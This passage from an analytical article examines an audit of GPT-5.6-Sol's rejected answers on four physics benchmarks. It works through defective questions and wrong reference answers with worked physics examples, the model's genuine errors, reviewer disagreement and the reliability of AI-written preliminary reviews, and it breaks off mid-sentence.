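$$\text{score} = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time, a grader that rejects half of all correct answers lowers the score by 45 points, while a grader that accepts half of all wrong answers raises it by only 5. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the first grader lowers the score by 5 points and the second raises it by 45. An LLM judge is therefore a sensible choice for strong models, even if it is somewhat lenient, but it is riskier for comparing strong models with weak ones.

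The audit's numbers provide a partial check on the new judge. If the answers that the original grader accepted were correct, the model got all 74 retained PRISM-Physics questions right in the audit run. The new judge accepted 94.6% of the model's answers to the same questions in later runs. On UGPhysics, under the same assumption, the model got 81 of 82 questions right (98.8%) in the audit run, and the new judge accepted 92.1% of its answers in later runs. So the new judge was, if anything, stricter than the reviewers on these two benchmarks, and it had few wrong answers to accept by mistake because the model was so accurate.

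Wrong answers that the judge accepted could inflate the score more on HLE-Physics, because the model makes more mistakes there. Its corrected score of 78.7% would be about 2.4 points too high if the judge accepted one in ten wrong answers and rejected no correct ones. That rate is only an illustration. Physicists would have to check a sample of the accepted answers to measure the real one.

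## Defective questions and wrong reference answers

Of the 143 benchmark errors, 86 came from HLE-Physics. The reviewers saw only rejected questions, but the defects they found also make up a large share of all the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol attempted in the audit runs:

| Benchmark | Questions attempted | Found defective | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | 43% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 26% |
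| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| Total | 502 | 143 | 28% |

These figures are minimums, because nobody checked the 252 questions on which the grader accepted an answer. Some of those could also be defective, since a model can pass a defective question by guessing the writer's intended assumption or by making the same mistake as the writer.

A benchmark error can be a wrong reference answer, contradictory conditions, ambiguous wording or missing information. The missing information may be data, such as a length, or an assumption, such as which of two common definitions applies. Ansari and colleagues do not report how many of the 143 cases are of each type, but they describe one case from each of the four benchmarks. Two of these cases have wrong reference answers, one lacks data and one has ambiguous wording.

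A full count of the defects by type would be useful, because some are much more open to dispute than others. Anyone who can do the calculation can confirm that a reference answer is wrong, but whether a missing assumption makes a question unfair depends on how much a solver should fill in.

### Four stars and two observers

The example from HLE-Physics concerns four distant stars, $S_1$ to $S_4$. One observer sees the same angle between every pair of them. A second observer, moving relative to the first, measures a right angle between $S_1$ and $S_2$, while $S_3$ appears $3\pi/4$ (135 degrees) away from each of those two. With $\theta_{ij}$ as the angle between stars $i$ and $j$ for the second observer, the task is to find

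$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

The reference answer was $-\sqrt2$, which cannot be right. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of this fraction can be negative. The model's answer was $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.586.

Finding the correct value takes a little relativity. Observers in relative motion see the same star in different directions, an effect called aberration, and they also measure different energies for its light. But for two rays with energies $E_i$ and $E_j$, all observers agree on the quantity $E_iE_j(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$. Suppose that going from the first observer to the second multiplies the energy of the light from star $i$ by a factor $D_i$. With a prime marking the second observer's angles, the angles must then change so that

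$$1-\cos\theta'_{ij} = \frac{1-\cos\theta_{ij}}{D_iD_j}$$

The factors $D_i$ are unknown, but there is a way to make them cancel. Four stars can form two pairs in three ways: 12 with 34, 13 with 24, and 14 with 23. For each way, multiply the two values of $1-\cos\theta$. Every star appears exactly once in each product, so the change of observer divides all three products by the same number, $D_1D_2D_3D_4$. The three products are equal for the first observer, who sees equal angles everywhere, and so they are also equal for the second. Dropping the primes again, two of them give

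$$(1-\cos\theta_{12})(1-\cos\theta_{34}) = (1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})$$

The right angle makes $1-\cos\theta_{12}$ equal to 1, and the angle of $3\pi/4$ makes $1-\cos\theta_{23}$ equal to $1+\sqrt2/2$. The requested ratio is therefore

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt2/2} = 2-\sqrt2$$

The question itself is consistent. The second observer would see the fourth star about 77 degrees from $S_1$ and $S_2$ and about 109 degrees from $S_3$. According to the reviewer, the question's worked solution reaches the correct algebraic expression and goes wrong only in the last step of arithmetic. The writer apparently understood the problem, but because of this error every model that solved it correctly scored zero on it.

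### Two spacecraft in a moving medium

In the PHYBench example, a medium flows through space at a constant velocity $\mathbf u$ relative to an inertial frame $S$. Two spacecraft move at the same unknown speed relative to the medium. In frame $S$ their speeds are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the angle $\alpha$ between their directions is acute. The task is to find the smallest possible value of $u$, taking relativity into account.

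In relativity, a speed $v$ has an associated factor $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, which grows with the speed. For an observer at rest in the medium, the factor for spacecraft $i$ is $\gamma_u\gamma_i(1-\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf u/c^2)$. Both spacecraft have the same speed through the medium, so these factors are equal, and $\gamma_u$ cancels:

$$\gamma_1\left(1-\frac{\mathbf v_1\cdot\mathbf u}{c^2}\right) = \gamma_2\left(1-\frac{\mathbf v_2\cdot\mathbf u}{c^2}\right)$$

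Rearranging gives

$$(\gamma_1\mathbf v_1-\gamma_2\mathbf v_2)\cdot\mathbf u = c^2(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$$

This equation fixes only the part of $\mathbf u$ that lies along the vector $\gamma_1\mathbf v_1-\gamma_2\mathbf v_2$. Any sideways part would make $u$ larger, so the smallest $u$ has none. Dividing by the length of the vector gives the model's answer:

$$u_{\min} = \frac{c^2\,|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|}{\sqrt{\gamma_1^2v_1^2+\gamma_2^2v_2^2-2\gamma_1\gamma_2v_1v_2\cos\alpha}}$$

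For example, if the speeds are $0.6c$ and $0.8c$ and the angle is 60 degrees, the medium must flow at $0.36c$ or faster. At that minimum, both spacecraft move through it at about $0.68c$.

The reference answer was a formula that simplifies to zero for every choice of speeds and angle, but zero is correct only when $v_1=v_2$. If $u$ were zero in this example, the medium would be at rest in $S$, and the spacecraft would move through it at different speeds, $0.6c$ and $0.8c$. The cause of the error is unknown. A copying mistake seems more likely than a misunderstanding of the physics, since it would be odd to specify three quantities in a problem whose answer doesn't depend on any of them.

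PHYBench's grader simplifies the reference answer before comparing, so a model that answered 0 would probably have received full marks.

The model was right in both the star and spacecraft problems, but the rule of precedence puts them among the 143 benchmark errors. Ansari and colleagues write that the model solved the problem correctly in many cases where the reference solution was wrong, but they don't say how many. The 95 grader errors are therefore a lower limit on how many of the 250 rejected answers were correct.

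### An electron with no distance

In the example from PRISM-Physics, the solver has to choose an electron's time of flight from a list of options. The text gives no distance, speed, energy or timing data. The reference answer is option (c), 33 nanoseconds. An electron could take that long to travel 10 centimetres at 3,000 kilometres per second, or a metre at ten times that speed, and the text gives no reason to prefer either case to countless others.

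GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question did not give enough information to single out any option, and the reviewer agreed. The missing measurements may have been in a figure or an earlier part of the exercise. The Yale team had removed the PRISM-Physics questions that depend on an image, but it could have missed a question that no longer mentions its figure.

The best available response to these questions was to point out the problem, but the scoring rule gave no credit for doing so. A model that picked an option at random had some chance of getting credit.

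### How fast does a damped particle return?

The UGPhysics example is harder to judge. A particle of mass $m$ experiences a restoring force $-kx$ and a resistive force $-r\dot x$. The question is whether, for certain initial conditions, the particle can "return to the equilibrium position more quickly" if $r<r_0$ than if $r=r_0$. The reference answer is no, and the model answered yes.

The question doesn't define $r_0$, but a physicist would recognise it as the critical value, $r_0=2\sqrt{mk}$. Below it, the particle swings back and forth through equilibrium as its motion dies away. At the critical value, the motion dies away without oscillation. If the particle starts from rest at a distance $x_0$ from equilibrium, its position at later times is

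$$x = x_0(1+\omega_0t)\,e^{-\omega_0t} \qquad\text{for } r=r_0$$

$$x = x_0\,e^{-\beta t}\left(\cos\omega t+\frac{\beta}{\omega}\sin\omega t\right) \qquad\text{for } r<r_0$$

where $\omega_0=\sqrt{k/m}$, $\beta=r/2m$ and $\omega=\sqrt{\omega_0^2-\beta^2}$. The expression for $r=r_0$ gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. The other one reaches zero, passes it and comes back.

Which particle returns more quickly depends on what "return" means. The table compares a particle with $r=0.7r_0$ to a critically damped one, taking $\omega_0$ as 1 per second:

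| Meaning of "return" | $r=0.7r_0$ | $r=r_0$ | Is the particle with less damping quicker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching equilibrium for the first time | 3.3 s | Never | Yes |
| Coming within 5% of the starting distance and staying there | 2.9 s | 4.7 s | Yes |
| Settling without overshooting | Impossible | Possible | No |
| Dying away faster in the long run | $e^{-0.7t}$ | $te^{-t}$ | No |

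The reviewer read the question literally, which makes the model's answer right, but noted that the question may have been meant to say "without overshoot". Textbooks often say that critical damping gives the fastest return without overshoot, and a student who remembered this would answer no and get the mark without calculating anything.

Only one value of $r_0$ makes sense of the question, whereas "return" has at least two reasonable meanings that give opposite answers. This difference weakens the case for expecting the model to work out the intended meaning of "return" from knowledge of textbooks, as a solver does for $r_0$.

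The wording also supports the literal meaning of "return". The phrase "for certain initial conditions" suggests that one example is enough for a yes, and starting from rest is one. If "return" meant settling without overshoot, the phrase would serve no purpose, because a particle with $r<r_0$ overshoots whatever its initial conditions.

Calling this a benchmark error seems right under either interpretation. If the question is taken literally, the reference answer is wrong. If the writer meant settling without overshoot, the question leaves out a condition that changes the answer. Still, a reviewer who expected solvers to know the textbook remark could have called this a model error.

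### The dispute over unstated assumptions

Physics questions always leave some assumptions unstated, such as that a "light" string has no mass or that a ball on a string meets no air resistance. Physicists fill in these conventions automatically, and in research they have to choose their own assumptions. Reviewers who excuse a model whenever a question leaves something out may therefore be excusing it from a skill that physics requires.

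The preprint's definition of a benchmark error limits this risk because it covers only assumptions that a solver needs and cannot infer from the text. The undefined $r_0$ would not count because its meaning is clear, but failing to specify which of two common definitions of a spin operator to use would count, since the choice changes the energy by a factor of four in one CritPt question.

This standard is reasonable for closed-ended questions. When the grader only compares the final result with a single reference answer, a solver who makes a different but defensible assumption gets zero. The question then mostly tests whether the solver can guess the writer's assumption. Testing the choice of assumptions properly would require a grader that accepts several answers or reads the justification.

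The standard is hard to apply because what can be inferred unambiguously depends on the reader. A convention that every specialist in superconductivity takes for granted may look like a gap to a PhD student from another field. The student also sees the model's response, and reading there that information is missing could make the gap seem more serious than it is. Both effects would cause some model errors to be classified as benchmark errors.

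The reviewers' disagreements suggest that the hardest thing to judge was whether a question and its reference answer were sound. Two reviewers gave conflicting labels on 56 questions. On 53 of these, one reviewer called the question or its reference answer defective and the other called both sound. On the other three, both reviewers considered the question sound but disagreed about whether the model's answer was right.

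In 34 of the 53 cases, the choice was between a benchmark error and a grader error, neither of which counts against the model. In the other 19, it was between a benchmark error and a model error, so the decision determined whether the model was to blame. Thirteen of these 19 came from HLE-Physics, the most specialised of the four benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues do not report how the third reviews decided the 19 cases or how many involved an unstated assumption.

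Researchers could settle many of these cases by having several specialists answer the original question without seeing the reference answer, the model's response or each other's work. If nearly all of them supplied the same missing assumption, a capable solver should be able to infer it, and a model that didn't would have made a mistake. If their assumptions differed, the question would be defective.

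The team excluded the defective questions from these four benchmarks, which limits the damage from a wrong decision because an excluded question doesn't affect the model's score. However, the remaining questions provide little evidence of how a model handles incomplete ones. These considerations don't apply to cases like the stars and the spacecraft, where the reference answer is wrong on any reading.

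### How defects get into a benchmark

Splitting and translating textbook exercises can lose information, as seems to have happened with the oscillator question from *UGPhysics*. An earlier part of the exercise may have defined $r_0$. That part, or the original Chinese wording, might also have clarified what "return" meant.

UGPhysics also excludes problems without a definite answer, such as estimates, proofs and explanations. That rule does not remove a question like the one about the oscillator, whose one-word answer is meaningful only with an explanation.

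Having people try the questions does not catch every defect. Students tested the PHYBench questions, but the reviewers still found defects in at least 13 of the 100 they could check. A student whose answer to a hard problem differs from the reference will usually assume the mistake is their own. To catch a wrong reference answer, someone has to check whether the student was right.

Humanity's Last Exam had a further problem, because its makers deliberately kept questions that AI models failed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, explain that contributors' questions first went to leading models, and went to human review only if the models failed them. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 reached human review.

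This filter was meant to find difficult questions, but it also favours defective ones. A model that solves the four-star problem correctly will disagree with a reference answer of $-\sqrt2$, so the question passes the filter as too hard for AI. Models can also appear to fail when they read an ambiguous question in its most natural sense but the writer meant something else.

If 2% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong reference answers, nearly all of those 1,400 questions would pass the filter, since a model would rarely arrive at the same wrong answer. They would make up about 11% of the 13,000 questions that passed. An initial share of 5% would rise to about 27%. The real increase was probably smaller, because some of the 70,000 attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question.

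Human reviewers then examined the questions, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to check a worked solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Some such limit was hard to avoid with 13,000 questions, but many graduate-level derivations take far longer to check. (The four-star answer was an exception, since its sign alone shows that it is wrong.) After releasing the exam, the organisers invited people to report errors through a bug bounty and carried out further audits.

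Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the exam at a rate of 15.4%. The Yale reviewers found defects in at least 43% of the text-only physics questions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one covers a broad exam and the other a single subject, and the Yale team counted missing assumptions and ambiguity as well as wrong answers. This stricter standard could explain part of the gap, which is another reason to count defects by type.

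As models improve, defects also account for a larger share of their failures. When *UGPhysics* came out in 2025, the best of the 31 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, had an accuracy of 49.8%. If 18% of the whole benchmark was defective, as in the Yale sample, defects could explain only about a third of that model's failures. In the audit run, GPT-5.6-Sol had 22 answers rejected on 100 questions, and 18 of them were on defective questions.

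## The mistakes the model did make

Eight of the 12 model errors came from HLE-Physics, three from PHYBench and one from UGPhysics. Ansari and colleagues do not describe each error in the preprint, so readers can't tell from it which were misreadings, which were algebra slips and which were misunderstandings of physics.

Ansari and colleagues call the 12 mistakes genuine model errors, a label that doesn't specify what kind of mistake each one was. DeepSeek-R1's answer to the three-ball problem, which left out one of two accelerations, would get the same label as an answer with a dropped minus sign. The News International described the 12 more narrowly, as "genuine physics errors".

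The UGPhysics error came from a single attempt, so it may have been a one-off. For the errors on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, the grader had rejected all five attempts, which suggests a more lasting difficulty, but the reviewers saw only one of the five answers. On PHYBench, they saw the answer with the highest partial credit, so they would get a wrong formula worth 47 points instead of a correct one that the grader had scored 0, as in the rope problem. The model may have solved some of these three questions on another attempt.

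### The 45 questions missed in later runs

Ansari and colleagues also looked at the 45 retained questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. These questions cover all six benchmarks, and 19 are from HLE-Physics. The attempts come from the later runs that produced the corrected scores.

The pass@4 scores show how many of the retained questions had no accepted answer at all:

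| Benchmark | Retained questions | No accepted answer in four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 10 |
| PHYBench | 87 | 4 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 | 1 |
| CritPt | 54 | 3 |
| Total | 462 | 26 |

On the remaining 19 of the 45 questions, exactly one of the model's answers was accepted. Ansari and colleagues suggest that small fixes, such as adding missing context or allowing more attempts, would repair most of the failures that benchmarks report. More attempts would probably help on these 19 questions, since the model has already succeeded once on each, but there is less reason to expect them to help on the other 26.

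The 45 questions may include some of the 12 model errors, because the team retained the questions behind those errors, but at least 33 of the 45 must be different questions. On HLE-Physics, the grader had rejected the model's answers to only 12 of the retained questions in the audit run (eight model errors and four grader errors). At least seven of the 19 missed HLE-Physics questions therefore had an accepted answer in that run, when the model had up to five tries. The count of 12 model errors excludes questions like these, which the model gets right only some of the time.

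Some of the 45 may not be the model's mistakes. On PRISM-Physics, the reviewers found no model errors, yet the new LLM judge rejected all four of the model's answers to each of three retained questions. On UGPhysics, the reviewers found one model error, and the judge rejected all four answers to each of five questions. A model rarely solves a problem once and then fails it four times, so it seems likely that the judge rejected some correct answers or that the original grader had accepted some wrong ones.

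Ansari and colleagues identify three patterns among the failures: the model answers a related question, overlooks a case the question allows, or uses a valid result where it does not apply.

### Answering a related question

One question concerns vacuum diagrams, drawings physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. Lines represent particles travelling between points where they interact, and in a vacuum diagram no line enters or leaves. Each diagram has a symmetry factor, the number of ways to rearrange its parts without changing it.

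The model found the factors 48, 16 and 128. These belong to the three diagrams with two interaction points in $\phi^4$ theory, a standard practice theory in which four lines meet at every point:

| Diagram | Rearrangements | Symmetry factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two points joined by four lines | $4!$ orders of the lines, and the points can swap | $24\times2=48$ |
| Two points joined by two lines, with a loop on each point | Each loop can flip, the two lines can swap, and the points can swap | $2\times2\times2\times2=16$ |
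| Two separate figure eights | 8 for each figure eight, and the two can swap | $8\times8\times2=128$ |

The sum of the factors is 192. The model added their reciprocals instead:

$$\frac{1}{48}+\frac{1}{16}+\frac{1}{128}=\frac{35}{384}$$

This mistake is easy to explain. A real calculation divides each diagram by its symmetry factor, so a physicist would usually want the reciprocals, and the sum of the factors themselves has little physical use. The model did the part that requires knowledge of field theory, then calculated the more useful quantity instead of the one requested.

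There is some case for the model's answer, because physicists sometimes use "symmetry factor" for the reciprocal, as when they say a diagram has a symmetry factor of one half. If a question doesn't make clear which meaning it uses, a reviewer could reasonably call it ambiguous, and the failure would then count as a benchmark error.

Ansari and colleagues put a double-slit question involving sodium in the same group. This kind of slip is easy to make in double-slit problems because one set-up has several similar quantities. For example, the distance from the central bright fringe to the first dark one is half the distance between neighbouring bright fringes, and a solver can get all the optics right and still give the wrong distance.

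### Overlooking an allowed case

On a question about superconductivity, the model overlooked the limit of zero hopping. Many theories of superconductors place electrons on a grid of sites, and the hopping strength $t$ sets how readily an electron moves from one site to the next. At $t=0$, electrons stay on their sites.

That limit can change the answer to a general question, because a claim that holds for every positive $t$, however small, can fail at $t=0$. In the attractive Hubbard model, a standard theory of this type, two electrons on the same site lower their energy by an amount $U$. When the attraction is strong, the electrons form pairs, and a pair moves between sites at a rate proportional to $t^2/U$. With a little hopping, the pairs can carry a current without resistance at low enough temperatures, but at $t=0$ the pairs still exist and cannot move, so there is no superconductivity.

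In CritPt challenge 18, the model made a different omission by missing cases with complex parameter values, which the problem allowed. A complex number has an imaginary part as well as a real one, so a search over real numbers cannot find these cases.

A quantum system with two states gives a simple example of the difference. Suppose the states have energies $a$ and $-a$ before a coupling $b$ mixes them. If $b$ is real, the energies after mixing are

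$$E=\pm\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

and they are equal only if both $a$ and $b$ are zero. If $b=b_1+ib_2$ is complex, the energies are

$$E=\pm\sqrt{a^2+b_1^2+b_2^2}$$

and three quantities have to be zero instead of two. In a material where these quantities vary with the three components of an electron's momentum, two conditions typically leave a curve on which the energies meet, while three leave isolated points. A solver who assumed a real coupling would get the shape wrong even with perfect algebra.

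The reviewers held the oscillator question from UGPhysics to its literal wording, which favoured the model. To be consistent, a literal reading should also count against the model when the wording allows zero hopping or complex parameters. One could object that physicists leave out such trivial or unusual cases all the time, and that a well-written question should mention them if they matter, but the same objection would apply to the oscillator question.

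### Using a result where it does not apply

In another question, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model did not allow for the fragments landing at different times. The forces between the fragments cancel, so the centre of mass continues along the original arc. The usual shortcut is to use this fact, which often determines where the last fragment lands. The shortcut works only if the fragments land together, because once one hits the ground, the ground pushes on it and the centre of mass leaves the arc.

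In a typical version of the problem, a shell breaks into two equal pieces at the top of its flight, a horizontal distance $d$ from the gun, and one piece lands back at the gun. Without the explosion, the shell would have landed at $2d$. If the pieces land at the same time, their average position must be $2d$, so the other piece lands at $4d$.

Now suppose the explosion also kicks one piece upward and the other downward. Let $T$ be the time that a piece takes to fall without a vertical kick, and let the far piece take $sT$. The kicks are equal and opposite, and the equations of free fall then give the near piece a time of $T/s$. To get back to the gun in that time, the near piece needs a backward speed of $sd/T$. The shell was moving forward at $d/T$, so conservation of momentum gives the far piece a forward speed of $2d/T+sd/T$. It lands at

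$$x=d+\left(\frac{2d}{T}+\frac{sd}{T}\right)sT=d(1+s)^2$$

If $s=1$, the far piece lands at the familiar $4d$. If it stays in the air twice as long as it would without a kick, it lands at $9d$, and if it stays up half as long, it lands at $2.25d$. Without information about the explosion's direction or energy, the centre-of-mass shortcut gives only one of many possible landing points.

The model took a sign from a paper about a related quantity when answering a question about the spectral action. The spectral action is a proposal for deriving gravity and the other forces from the spectrum, or possible values, of a single mathematical object called the Dirac operator.

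Closely related operators in this area can have terms with opposite signs. Calculations of the spectral action use an expansion in which one term depends on the curvature $R$ of space. For the ordinary Laplacian, the operator that describes how heat spreads, that term is proportional to $+R/6$. For the square of the Dirac operator, it is proportional to $-R/12$, because the electron-like fields on which the operator acts add $-R/4$. Someone who copied the sign from a paper on the Laplacian would therefore get the wrong sign for the square of the Dirac operator, even if the paper was correct. Testing the formula on a sphere, where the spectrum is known exactly, would reveal the mistake.

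### Is the physics correct?

On the vacuum diagrams, the model got the physics right and only the answer wrong, which is not true of all these failures. It had the right diagrams and factors but mishandled three numbers.

It is much less fair to say that the projectile mistake wasn't a physics error. The centre-of-mass theorem is correct, but knowing when a theorem applies is part of knowing it. A physics student who assumed without reason that the fragments landed together would rightly lose marks for physics. Ansari and colleagues count modelling and the choice of assumptions as physics when they explain why the subject is hard, so they can't easily leave them out when they describe the model's mistakes.

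One way to tell a misreading from a physics error is to imagine a hint that would fix the answer. Telling the model to add the factors and not their reciprocals would only clarify the request, while telling it that the fragments may land at different times would give it a step of the solution. By this test, the missed zero-hopping limit and the borrowed sign also look like physics errors, though small ones, since checking limits and signs is routine for a theorist. The complex parameters are harder to classify. If the problem stated that the parameters could be complex, the model misread it, but if a solver had to work this out, the omission was a physics error.

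Using a result beyond its safe range can be reasonable physics if the solver notices that a condition has failed and has some reason to go on anyway. Sous cites Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, who studied phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet, by working in $4-\varepsilon$ dimensions. The calculation is manageable when $\varepsilon$ is small, and they then set $\varepsilon=1$ to reach the three dimensions of ordinary space. They knew they were going beyond the small-$\varepsilon$ range, and other physicists could compare the results with experiments.

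The distinction also matters to someone using the model's work. A physicist who sees 48, 16 and 128 in a solution can spot and correct the wrong sum in a few seconds. But a landing distance of $4d$ looks reasonable, and the reader will notice the error only if they think of the missing condition themselves.

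## What the 12 in 250 and the higher scores can show

The reviewers blamed the model on 12 of the 250 rejected questions, or 4.8%. This share is not the model's error rate. It can be low because the model makes few mistakes, or because a benchmark has so many defects that the model's mistakes are a small part of the rejections.

The share of attempts that fail on sound questions is closer to what most people mean by an error rate. The corrected scores give an estimate of it, because they come from four attempts at each retained question. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it compares with the other two quantities as follows:

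| Benchmark | Rejections blamed on the model | Failed attempts at retained questions | Questions found defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 8 of 98 (8.2%) | 99 of 464 (21.3%) | 86 of 202 (42.6%) |
| PHYBench | 3 of 56 (5.4%) | 34 of 348 (9.8%) | 13 of 100 (13.0%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 0 of 74 (0.0%) | 16 of 296 (5.4%) | 26 of 100 (26.0%) |
| UGPhysics | 1 of 22 (4.5%) | 26 of 328 (7.9%) | 18 of 100 (18.0%) |
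| Total | 12 of 250 (4.8%) | 175 of 1,436 (12.2%) | 143 of 502 (28.5%) |

The audit's LLM judge decided which attempts failed, so the middle column may include a few correct answers.

On the retained HLE-Physics questions, the model was wrong about one time in five, compared with about half the time under the original scoring. The new error rate is much lower, but still high for anyone who plans to use the answers without checking them.

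Ansari and colleagues say that the raw rejection rates on HLE-Physics and PHYBench overstate the model's errors by roughly a factor of ten. This is right for the audit runs, where only 8 of the 98 rejections on HLE-Physics were the model's fault. The overstatement is smaller when counted by attempts. The failure rate on HLE-Physics fell from 52.7% to 21.3% after the corrections, a factor of about 2.5. On PHYBench it fell from 73.5% to 9.8%, a factor of 7.5.

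The preprint also concludes that the true error rate of frontier models is now far below the share of defective questions in the available benchmarks. This fits PRISM-Physics, where defects were nearly five times as common as failed attempts. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, they were about twice as common. On PHYBench, the defect rate was 13.0% and the failure rate was 9.8%, a gap too small to call "far below".

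### What five attempts filter out

On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, a question reached the reviewers only if the grader had rejected five answers to it. This rule removes the model's mistakes much more effectively than it removes the benchmark's. Suppose the model has a fixed chance of going wrong each time it tries a certain question, and that the attempts are independent:

| Chance of a wrong answer on each attempt | Chance that all five are wrong |
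| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.032% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 32.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% |

A mistake the model makes one time in five would almost never reach a reviewer, but a wrong reference answer makes the grader reject every correct answer, however many attempts the model has. The 250 cases therefore include nearly all the wrong reference answers that a strong model would expose, but only the model's most persistent mistakes.

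In the later runs on the retained HLE-Physics questions, the model failed 99 attempts. Forty of those were on the ten questions it never got right, and the other 59 were on questions it answered correctly at least once in four tries. The audit's rule would have excluded the questions behind those 59 failures from review, because each had at least one accepted answer.

The table allows a rough estimate of what an audit with one attempt per question would have found. Its 175 failed attempts came from four rounds, an average of about 44 per round. If all 44 were the model's fault, and the 238 benchmark and grader errors stayed the same, the model would be to blame for 44 of 282 rejections, or 16%. On HLE-Physics alone, the figure would be 25 of 115, or 22%.

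But the audit allowed only one attempt on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, where the reviewers found one model error in 96 cases. They found 11 in 154 cases on the two benchmarks with up to five attempts. If the five-attempt rule were the main reason for the low total, model errors should be more common on the single-attempt benchmarks.

HLE-Physics is harder, which explains some of this. The 16% estimate is also probably too high. It implies about ten model errors on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, where the reviewers found one, so the new judge may have been too strict on those benchmarks. A one-attempt audit would most likely have put the model's share between 5% and 16%, with most of the increase on HLE-Physics.

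The rule of precedence also lowers the count, so the 12 may understate how many times the model got the physics wrong. Nobody has counted the model's own mistakes on the defective questions. If it made them as often as it failed on the retained questions, about 22 of the 143 answers would contain one. This estimate assumes that the defective questions are no harder than the others, which may be wrong.

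### How firm the labels are

With only 12 model errors, changing a few labels would noticeably change the result. Chance adds uncertainty too. If the 250 cases were a random sample from a large pool of similar rejections, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of model errors would be roughly 3% to 8%. For PRISM-Physics, which had no model errors in 74 cases, the interval would run from zero to about 4%.

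These intervals are a rough guide, because the team drew questions at random for only two of the four benchmarks. They also don't account for wrong labels, and the reviewers often disagreed about the labels.

Of the 196 questions with two reviewers, 28.6% received conflicting labels. The rate was highest on PRISM-Physics, at 19 of 51, and lowest on PHYBench, at 10 of 47. Two people who assigned the labels at random, in the proportions of the final counts, would disagree about 53% of the time. The students therefore did clearly better than chance, but the right label was not always obvious to them. They would score about 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

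In 22 of these conflicts, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. That is 11% of the questions with two reviews.

Though few overall, the 22 disputes make up most of the cases in which either reviewer blamed the model. A label both reviewers agreed on was final, so they agreed on a model error at most 12 times. Adding the 22 disputes gives at most 34 cases. The reviewers disagreed on at least about 65% of these, which makes "model error" the least settled of the three labels.

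The disputes also make it possible to calculate a worst case for the model. Suppose that every dispute involving a "model error" label should have gone against the model, and that none of them had already done so:

| Benchmark | Model errors in the final count | Disputes involving a "model error" label | Highest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 8 | 13 | 21 of 98 (21.4%) |
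| PHYBench | 3 | 6 | 9 of 56 (16.1%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 0 | 2 | 2 of 74 (2.7%) |
| UGPhysics | 1 | 1 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Total | 12 | 22 | 34 of 250 (13.6%) |

The real total is probably well below 34, because some of the 12 are probably disputes that the third reviewer decided against the model. The reviewer must have decided the two PRISM-Physics disputes in the model's favour, since that benchmark has no model errors in the final count.

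The bound doesn't cover the 54 questions that only one student reviewed. If a second student had reviewed them and disagreed at the same rates, there would have been about five more disputes over whether the model was responsible. Counting those against the model too gives 39 in 250, or 16%.

Neither figure accounts for cases in which two reviewers made the same mistake. Apart from that, the finding that most rejections were not due to model errors is well supported. Even if model errors caused 16% of rejections, the benchmark or the grader caused five in six. The exact figure of 4.8% is much less certain, and on HLE-Physics the range from 8% to 21% is wide enough to change how one would describe the model.

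### The AI-written preliminary review

Two reviewers could easily make the same mistake if the AI-written preliminary review misled them both. The audit protocol does not name the model that wrote this review, so GPT-5.6-Sol may have assessed its own answers.

A recent dispute in astronomy shows what can go wrong. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines an online project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in published astrophysics papers. The project claimed to have found 872 major errors, almost all from a detailed check of 659 papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew.

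The first claim on the list was about a paper on the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity, the amount of elements heavier than helium in it. The AI model flagged the statement that simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, so it was not an error. The AI model's proposed correction gave too much weight to one calibration method that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

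Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are AI model mistakes that experts could spot quickly. Torrey checked too few to give a rate. Still, an AI reviewer with the same tendency would make the Yale students more likely to find fault with questions and reference answers. Such faults are labelled "benchmark error", which never counts against the model being tested.

Kagan-Kans also describes a case in which an AI model correctly identified errors in a benchmark's solutions. Suvrat Raju's team first found that GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of the unpublished problems in TheoPhysEval. The team then gave the model the human-written solutions to the remaining problems and prompted it to find its mistakes. Its response instead identified subtle errors in the solutions. The final count was 49 correct answers out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted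 that he had written one of the faulty solutions.

The Yale cases resemble Raju's more closely than Torrey's. Deciding whether a paper describes its evidence too generously takes judgement, but a calculation can show whether four stars can produce a negative ratio. A student who doubts an AI model's claim that a reference answer is wrong can do the calculation. Claims that a question is ambiguous or lacks an assumption are harder to check this way, so the AI review could have had more influence on those decisions.

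The disagreements are some evidence that the students did not simply follow the preliminary review. In each of the 56 cases where their labels differed, at least one student must have departed from the review, or the two must have read it differently. The 140 matching pairs are harder to interpret because the shared review could have produced some of the agreement, so the 28.6% disagreement rate may understate how often two independent physicists would disagree.

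### Where the higher scores came from

The corrections raised GPT-5.6-Sol's scores on all four benchmarks:

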